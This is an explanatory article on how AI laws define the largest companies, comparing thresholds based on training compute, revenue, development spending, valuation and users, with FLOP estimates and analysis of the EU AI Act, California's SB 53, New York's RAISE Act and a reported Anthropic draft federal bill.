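# How to define the largest AI companies in law: thresholds based on compute, revenue, spending, valuation and users

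## What is a company size threshold, and what should it stand in for?

A company size threshold is a measurable cutoff that determines which companies a law applies to. Companies above it have duties that companies below it are wholly or partly exempt from. Such thresholds are common outside technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives two American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets are supervised more closely by the Federal Reserve. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union now set similar thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI) because they want many of their rules to apply only to the largest developers. The set of companies a rule applies to is its coverage.

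"Largest" is harder to define for AI companies than for banks. On 27 July 2026, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, announced an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the lab was valued at $32 billion, had no product or revenue, and expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) put the total SSI had raised at $7 billion and suggested that a first product might be close. In May 2026, a GeekWire column counted twelve AI labs with nothing on sale and a combined valuation approaching $130 billion.

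A conglomerate might sell $200 billion worth of groceries, engines and insurance a year and employ sixty people to adapt other firms' AI models for its warehouses. A threshold based on total sales would count it among the largest AI companies, though hardly anyone who wanted to regulate AI would have it in mind.

Legislators and scholars have used or proposed five main measures:

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.
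- Revenue is a company's income from sales before costs, counted either across every line of business (gross revenue) or for AI products and services alone (AI revenue).
- Development spending is what a company spends on building, training, securing and testing AI models.
- Valuation is the market price of a listed company's shares taken together, or the price that a private company's latest share sale implies.
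- Monthly active users are the distinct people who use a service at least once in a month.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of such numbers to improve the model's output, so it takes a very large number of operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a million billion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop at that speed would need about 116 days. FLOP is a count of operations, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second.

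The answer to the puzzle depends on the measure. In July 2026, no test based on revenue or users would have covered Safe Superintelligence. A valuation test set at $10 billion would have covered it, and probably the conglomerate too. A compute test would cover the lab only if its training runs were large enough, and a tenfold increase in computing power could put it over the threshold within a year. A compute test would not cover the conglomerate, because it trains no large models, and neither would a spending test set well above the cost of paying and equipping sixty people.

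### What a size line can be for

These laws use company size as a measurable proxy for the concern behind each rule. AI rules address at least five different concerns, and no single number tracks them all.

A size threshold can stand in for dangerous capability, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Training compute is the closest measure of this, though still an imprecise one, because models generally become more capable as developers train them with more computation. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, point out that compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on stacked proxies easily drift away from their purpose. The word "frontier", the usual label for the most capable models, is also ambiguous. Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of expert workshops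 held in 2023, found people using it both for models that go beyond anything built before and for any model above a certain level of risk. A rule aimed at the newest models needs a threshold that rises as the field advances, while a rule aimed at risky models can keep a fixed threshold, which will eventually cover many models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought a definition based on the moving frontier was more feasible.

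Market power depends on a company's share of a particular market, so the natural measure is its AI revenue relative to its competitors'. Gross revenue is a poor measure because the conglomerate's $200 billion doesn't give it control over the price of AI services. Valuation is too, because it reflects what investors expect a company to earn later, and a lab without customers has no market power yet.

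The number of users is the obvious measure of a company's reach over the public. Some models may do harm in proportion to how many people use them, as Bullock and colleagues note, and a free service can have an enormous audience but little income. But a user count doesn't show what people use the model for. Bommasani and colleagues single out systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, where a modest number of users can affect many people.

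A size threshold can also stand in for the ability to pay for compliance, which is the usual reason for exempting startups. When Toner and Fist wrote, training one of the largest models cost tens of millions of dollars or more, sometimes hundreds of millions, so a compute threshold set at that level automatically exempted small developers. Caputo (2025) argues that the link between compute and a developer's resources is weakening. It depended on companies improving their models by scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally the most compute-intensive stage of training, and he saw increasing evidence that this period was ending. A more direct test would use a financial measure. Revenue could work for an established firm, but development spending is a better sign for a lab that relies on investors, since a company that has raised $7 billion can afford compliance lawyers even if it has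 no revenue.

Finally, the threshold for a tax or levy should depend on what is being taxed. If the company must pay in cash, the threshold should be based on revenue or, preferably, profit. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no revenue in July 2026. If the levy falls on shares or shareholders' gains, the threshold should be based on valuation. Valuation can be far higher than revenue or profit, because a $32 billion valuation is a price per share multiplied by the number of shares, and most of those shares may never have been sold at that price.

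### Catching too much and missing too much

Every proxy covers some firms that should be exempt (over-inclusion) and misses some that should be covered (under-inclusion). For example, a gross revenue threshold of $500 million meant to identify dangerous AI developers could cover a conglomerate that doesn't develop dangerous AI and miss a lab that does but earns less than $500 million.

Covering too many companies does a different kind of harm from covering too few. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, worry that a threshold that covers too many takes up the attention of regulators who have little technical expertise to spare, and burdens startups. A threshold that misses companies it should cover leaves the original danger in place. Which error is worse depends on the duty the threshold triggers. Filing a two-page notice once a year is almost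 no burden for a firm covered by mistake, so the threshold for that duty can be low. The threshold for requiring a licence before a firm trains a model should be higher, because the burden is much greater.

Raising or lowering a threshold trades over-inclusion against under-inclusion, and so does joining two tests with "or" rather than "and". Bullock and colleagues illustrate this with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if its developer had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train it, *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test guarded against under-inclusion by catching efficient models that used less compute. The final version guarded against over-inclusion instead, covering a model only if it exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP *and* cost more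 than $100 million to train. At the time the cost test changed nothing, since any training run that large cost more than $100 million, but it would have exempted more and more models as computing grew cheaper.

Toner and Fist describe a similar choice for whole regimes. A legislature can start with a very high threshold and add criteria that cover more models, or it can start broad and exempt companies that meet certain conditions. US copyright law takes the broad approach with online services. Many face potential liability, but those that remove infringing material when notified get a safe harbour.

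### Covering a model or covering a company

A law can attach to a product or to the firm that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. Drug regulation applies primarily to each drug, and what a maker does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill riskier. Much banking regulation applies to the bank, because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight.

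Training compute describes a model, while revenue, development spending and valuation describe a company. User counts can describe either. The distinction matters because some risks lie in the company rather than in any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to cover companies according to what they spend, give three examples: a foreign adversary stealing a badly guarded algorithm, an insider sabotaging safety systems, and a developer secretly abolishing an internal check on its own conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of what auditors should examine. It traces risk to the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and adds that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so it is not independent support for their view.

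Rules about models are also hard to draft, because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust existing models, and someone must decide when an altered model counts as a new one. That decision isn't needed if the company must instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

A threshold based on a single model can trigger duties that apply to the whole company. Under one design that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, a developer that has trained one model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes on duties covering all its risky activities. California's SB 53 combines a similar compute threshold with a revenue test for the heavier duties. A mixed design can cover security and governance inside the company, but it has the weaknesses of whichever measure triggers the duties.

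### The scoping chapter of the California Report

The scoping chapter of the California Report is the fullest general treatment of these choices. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and a group of academics completed it in June 2025. In the chapter, Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and assigns more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. They sort the possible quantities into four types, each with a precedent from another field.

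| What the line measures | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from US rules on logging workplace injuries |
| The cost of development | Compute-related cost of a model | US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant in listed industries, or 250 tons in others |
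| The model | Score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | Accessible parts of US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra duties |

Gross revenue and valuation belong in the first row, and the chapter puts training compute in the second. Development spending doesn't fit neatly into either row, because it describes a whole company but includes only its AI work.

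Their default advice is to choose the type of threshold that fits the rule's aim. A rule meant to shelter startups would use head count or revenue, one meant to prevent misuse would use capability tests, and one meant to address large-scale disruption would use measures of impact. Three practical criteria complicate the choice.

Determination time is when a metric's value can first be known. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns a model's capabilities only after training and its user count only after release. A rule about training data is of little use if a company learns that it is covered only after the model is on the market. Measurability depends partly on agreement about how to count, because disputes can stall a law. External verifiability is whether outsiders can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI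 under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

None of the five measures does well on all three. Compute is available early, but checking it may require access to the data centre. A listed company's valuation is public on every trading day, but a private company's changes only when it sells shares, and the details of a sale may not be public. Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence, for example, did not disclose the size of their deal. Developers of open models, which anyone may download and run, often cannot count their own users.

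Every measure has a more basic problem, which is that most risks increase gradually while the duties attached to a threshold start all at once. A model trained with 0.99 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is about as dangerous as a similar one trained with 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> puts every duty on the second developer and none on the first. Moving the threshold creates the same problem at a different point. Several tiers with increasing duties would make each jump smaller but wouldn't remove it.

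The chapter is sceptical of generic tests of company size. Small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, and Bommasani and colleagues observed that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by a conventional measure such as head count. A company-wide figure can also capture large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. This is a strong objection to head count and gross revenue, but a much weaker one to AI revenue or AI development spending, which exclude a company's other business. A small firm with a dangerous model could still fall below either threshold.

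They conclude that a law should not rely on training compute alone, and that compute works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look. They also want regulators to be able to change both the threshold number and the measure it applies to. Their March 2025 draft received more than 60 responses. Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but everyone who commented on them acknowledged significant flaws.

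## What does a training-compute threshold measure?

A training-compute threshold relies on an estimate, because no instrument measures the total directly. The developer calculates it either from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models accept both methods and allow an error of up to 30%.

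### Estimating from the model and from the chips

The first method uses a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often part of a word, that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the usual American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

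Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and wrongly put the model far over the threshold.

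The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, wait for one another or restart after a fault. If 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, run at 40% utilisation for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), they perform about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This cluster would cross the EU threshold on its fifteenth day and reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about 145 days.

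DeepSeek published enough about its model to try both methods. It reported 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on chips that can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. At full speed, the chips would perform 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time, so the first method's answer implies a utilisation of about 35%, which is plausible. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the same chips run twice as fast. An outsider who used the faster speed and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate more than twice the true total. An error of that size would wrongly place a model trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, though it would make no difference for a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup>.

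### The European and American lines

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | 10<sup>23</sup>, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The model normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
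| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and the results of safety tests |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | A transparency report with each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents |

In the EU, a model that meets the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that some particular characteristic of the model means it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The EU can also designate smaller models that it considers a systemic risk, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points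 out.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later US bills back to it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10<sup>26</sup>. SB 53 originally also covered foundation models below the threshold, but amendments made to answer the bill's opponents removed them, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Unlike the European rules, SB 53 has no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless, or for adding a dangerous model below it. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, also depend on the developer's revenue.

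### What counts toward the total

After pretraining a model, a developer usually trains it further on smaller sets of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). A law that counted only pretraining would miss much of what makes a recent model capable.

The AI Act counts cumulative training compute. Its recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Both SB 53 and the old executive order count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't get below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

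The first formula undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem before it learns from any of them, and each generated token takes about 2 operations per parameter. If the developer keeps one attempt in ten, generating the attempts takes 20 operations per parameter for every token the model learns from, in addition to the usual 6. The formula counts only those 6, so it would miss more than three quarters of the work. The hardware method avoids this problem because the chips also run during the discarded attempts.

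Synthetic data is text that one model writes for training another. Writing a trillion tokens with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, would take about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU line. Training Llama 3.1 itself took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The difference matters for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher". Recital 111 lists the generation of synthetic data but not the training of the model that generated it, so a student can acquire much of its teacher's ability while its own compute count stays low. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute.

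The Commission also uses compute to decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Under its guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1, that would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold. If the modifier can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the Commission substitutes a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to be so large.

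California gets a similar result with a different rule. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore does not take on that company's duties.

### Four ways to stay under the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, 2025) focuses on four techniques that reduce the training compute a model needs while preserving or improving what it can do.

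- **Fine-tuning** can add a great deal of capability for very little compute. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, surveyed improvements of this general kind, including better prompting and access to tools. Most of them helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, usually for under 1% of the original training cost.
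- **Model reuse** lets a developer begin from something already trained. Distillation is one form of it.
- **Model expansion** means training a small model, enlarging it by adding parameters, and continuing from there. The early tokens are cheap because the model was still small when it learned from them.
- **Extra inference compute** moves the work to a later stage. Inference is the running of a finished model, and a model that spends longer on each answer, or tries several answers and picks the best, can match one that cost much more to train.

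As their title suggests, Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds and repair them. For the first three techniques, the natural repair is to count the compute used to train a model's predecessors as well as the model itself. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and then builds a successor from it with another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Each step is below the EU threshold, but the total is above it. This rule would catch compute hidden in an earlier model but not a true saving, because a developer who reaches the same ability with fewer operations has a lower total under any counting rule.

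No rule for counting training compute can cover the fourth technique, because the extra computation happens after training, sometimes on a customer's own machines. A regulator would need another test, such as measuring what the model can do when it has plenty of time to work.

If every descendant of a large open model inherits that model's compute, thousands of small companies that fine-tune such models end up above the threshold. The Commission's one-third rule and California's definition avoid this outcome. A legislature that wants to count inherited compute but exempt these firms needs a separate test for who did the computing.

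### Does compute still track danger?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that it was the best metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability, a developer can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders such as a cloud provider can check it. Measuring it also takes little effort, whereas testing a model's abilities thoroughly takes expert time. They did not claim that compute measures danger. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results help decide which precautions the developer must take.

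The correlation is based on scaling laws. As developers increase compute, with parameters and data in suitable proportion, a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, so they can forecast the improvement before paying for the training run.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that scaling laws predict a model's average error on text but are little help in predicting when it will acquire a particular ability, such as writing working attack code. She added that small recent models were outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before because of better data and training methods. No deployed model had yet reached the executive order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, she noted, and she concluded that the thresholds as designed were short-sighted and likely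 to fail to reduce risk.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would match one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP two years and three months earlier.

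In their 2025 paper, Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for covering companies based on what they spend, and they see the arrival of reasoning models as a further reason to doubt compute thresholds. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, which it learns to do mostly through reinforcement learning.

Developments since 2024 support the critics' case, because a model trained with less compute has proved much better at mathematics than one trained with more. In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek later reported that the conversion took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly a twentieth of what V3 had used. R1's total is therefore about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which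 is much weaker at mathematics. The EU's threshold therefore covers GPT-4 but not R1.

Newer models no longer reliably use more training compute than older ones. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, the better model, because it gained more from additional reinforcement learning than from scaling up pretraining again. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary.

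Reinforcement learning seems to have used little compute only in the first reasoning models, and developers soon scaled it up. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. By late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the leading models were at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, ten times the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that no deployed model had reached when Hooker wrote. The companies with the most capable models still do enormous amounts of training, if training includes reinforcement learning, as it explicitly does in SB 53.

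The record supports the modest claim that Heim and Koessler made. A compute threshold separates developers training with 10<sup>27</sup> operations from those using 10<sup>23</sup> very well, but it is unreliable for models within about a factor of ten of the threshold, and R1 fell in that range. The EU can designate such a model individually. California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so a developer with R1's efficiency could stay well under 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have no obligations under the law.

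### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Under its main provisions, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models, and Commerce could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

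The draft set its size threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its most quoted numbers are thresholds of harm. Commerce could seek a blocking order only over a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Safety advocates were angry about other parts of the draft, complaining mainly that it made a dangerous model too hard to block and let evaluators certify themselves.

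David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked that number the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, EconoTimes reports, he argued that smaller firms would find compliance costs harder to absorb than the big laboratories would, which could strengthen the companies already in the lead. EconoTimes also puts the proposed threshold at about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models.

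The hundredfold gap is real, but whether the bill would cover startups depends on whether 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP was its only test. Neither 24/7 Wall St. nor EconoTimes mentions a second one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic's own earlier framework, published in June 2026, would apply to models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP only if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

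The draft bill probably includes the same revenue or spending test, though this is unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in that framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But Cimino added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law, and a framework's scope can change in drafting.

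If it did, Sacks's objection mostly fails. A startup with $50 million in AI revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt however much compute it used. The Next Web counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as covered under the framework, with Meta a possible fifth. For the framework to "eventually" cover many more companies, they would have to grow past $500 million in AI sales or $1 billion in research spending. Some will, and a lab such as Safe Superintelligence could pass the spending test before it sells anything, but few people would call most of those companies small.

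Sacks would have a stronger case if the draft had only the compute threshold, though still not for most of Silicon Valley. At the speed and utilisation used in the hardware example above, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is around $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The price will fall as chips improve, so more startups that train their own large models would cross the threshold. Many other startups build products on someone else's model and train little or nothing. They would cross it only if the law also counted the compute used to train the original model. In that case, a startup that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 would already be covered, because it would start at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Sacks's prediction therefore depends on the draft's rule for modified models as well as its financial test.

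The burden on a startup caught this way might also be lighter than Sacks supposes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. This would reduce small firms' costs but also make the audits less valuable, which worries the bill's other critics.

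Hashim also reports that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The US training-compute threshold for the duties it replaced would drop from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state law because it was "not precise enough".

Sacks asked in the title of his post whether 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is still the frontier. It isn't, because the leading models are near 10<sup>27</sup>. That gap is decisive if the bill is meant for the companies furthest ahead. It matters much less if the bill is meant for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a model does not become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate,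 a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in October 2026 could do about what a 10<sup>26</sup> model could have done in the summer of 2024, when California's legislators were debating SB 1047, which used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

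## How is revenue counted, and should only AI revenue count?

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from every line of business counts. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. A lab with $50 million in sales therefore meets the revenue threshold if its parent company has sales of $10 billion.

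Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to developers that pass the revenue test, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. A developer that passes only the compute test must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, with details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer, which passes both tests, must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from models it uses internally.

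Revenue also affects which developers face fines. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but would not face that penalty.

### From no revenue test to $500 million

Until mid-July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test and covered every developer above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, set out an amendment to also require annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to spare smaller startups and was responding to the California Report, which had found training compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to cover.

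That was an odd response, because the same chapter of the California Report advises against generic tests of company size. The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed nine days before the hearing. The framework offered two alternative tests, one based on revenue and the other on spending about $1 billion a year on research and development or capital, but the committee adopted only the revenue test. A lab funded by investors could have met the spending test with little revenue, so leaving that test out created a gap that remains in the law.

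By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among changes that responded to the bill's opponents, along with a lower maximum fine ($1 million instead of $10 million) and the removal of independent audits. The $500 million figure looks more like the result of negotiation than an estimate of which companies are dangerous or can afford to comply.

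The September changes applied the full duties to fewer companies, but they also created the lighter set of duties for smaller frontier developers. Suppose three companies have each trained a model above the compute threshold. The one with $600 million in revenue would have the full duties under both versions. The one with $300 million would go from the full duties to the lighter ones. The one with $50 million, which the July amendment would have exempted, would have to publish a basic report and report incidents.

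### The same test in New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the compute-cost test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that this narrowed the group of developers with the heavier duties.

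The three states now word their revenue tests almost identically. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places the heavier duties on a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, "collectively had annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, has the same definition. The states differ more in the duties they impose on companies that meet the test.

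| Law | In force from | Duties that only large frontier developers have |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus registration every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly registration with a fee; the framework and a yearly independent audit start in 2028 |

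New York's regulator will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered, according to Gluck. The list will show which companies consider themselves above the threshold, but readers won't be able to tell from it whether a missing company should have registered, because private American companies do not normally have to publish their accounts.

### What counts as a year's revenue?

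None of the three laws defines "annual gross revenues". They count revenue from the preceding calendar year and do not limit it to sales made in the state or in the United States. They do not specify how to treat sales through partners or between affiliates.

The choice of period matters because AI companies can grow very quickly. News reports usually give their revenue as an annualised run rate, which is the revenue from a recent period, often a single month, scaled up to a full year. A company that earned $50 million last month has a run rate of $600 million, even if it earned nothing before that.

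Suppose a lab sells $10 million worth of AI services in January 2026 and its sales then grow by 20% a month. It earns about $396 million over the year, so it is not a large frontier developer at any time in 2027. But its run rate passes $500 million in September 2026 and reaches about $890 million in December. If sales kept growing at that rate, the lab would earn about $3.5 billion in 2027 while owing only the basic duties. The heavier duties would begin on 1 January 2028, and in Illinois the lab would have a further 90 days before the audit requirement applied. Growth of 20% a month multiplies sales about ninefold in a year. That is extreme, but Anthropic's run rate grew by about as much during 2025, from about $1 billion to about $9 billion.

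A law could avoid the delay by using the run rate, but the number would be less reliable. A lab that received a single licence payment of $45 million would have a run rate of $540 million that month and perhaps close to nothing the next. Companies also calculate run rates differently. Some multiply a month's revenue by twelve, some multiply a quarter's by four, and some count only subscriptions and other recurring contracts. A calendar-year total is available later, but an accountant can audit it, and using it keeps a company's status the same for a whole year.

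A developer's reported revenue also depends on how it counts sales through partners. Many businesses buy access to an AI model through a cloud company, which keeps part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer might record revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 (gross treatment) or revenue of $80 (net treatment), with the same profit either way.

When a developer sells AI services through a cloud company, the revenue it records under US accounting rules depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. The developer records the full price if it controls the service, but only what the cloud company passes on if the cloud company controls it. Signs of control include being responsible for making the service work and setting the price. Two developers with similar sales can therefore report different revenue if their contracts differ.

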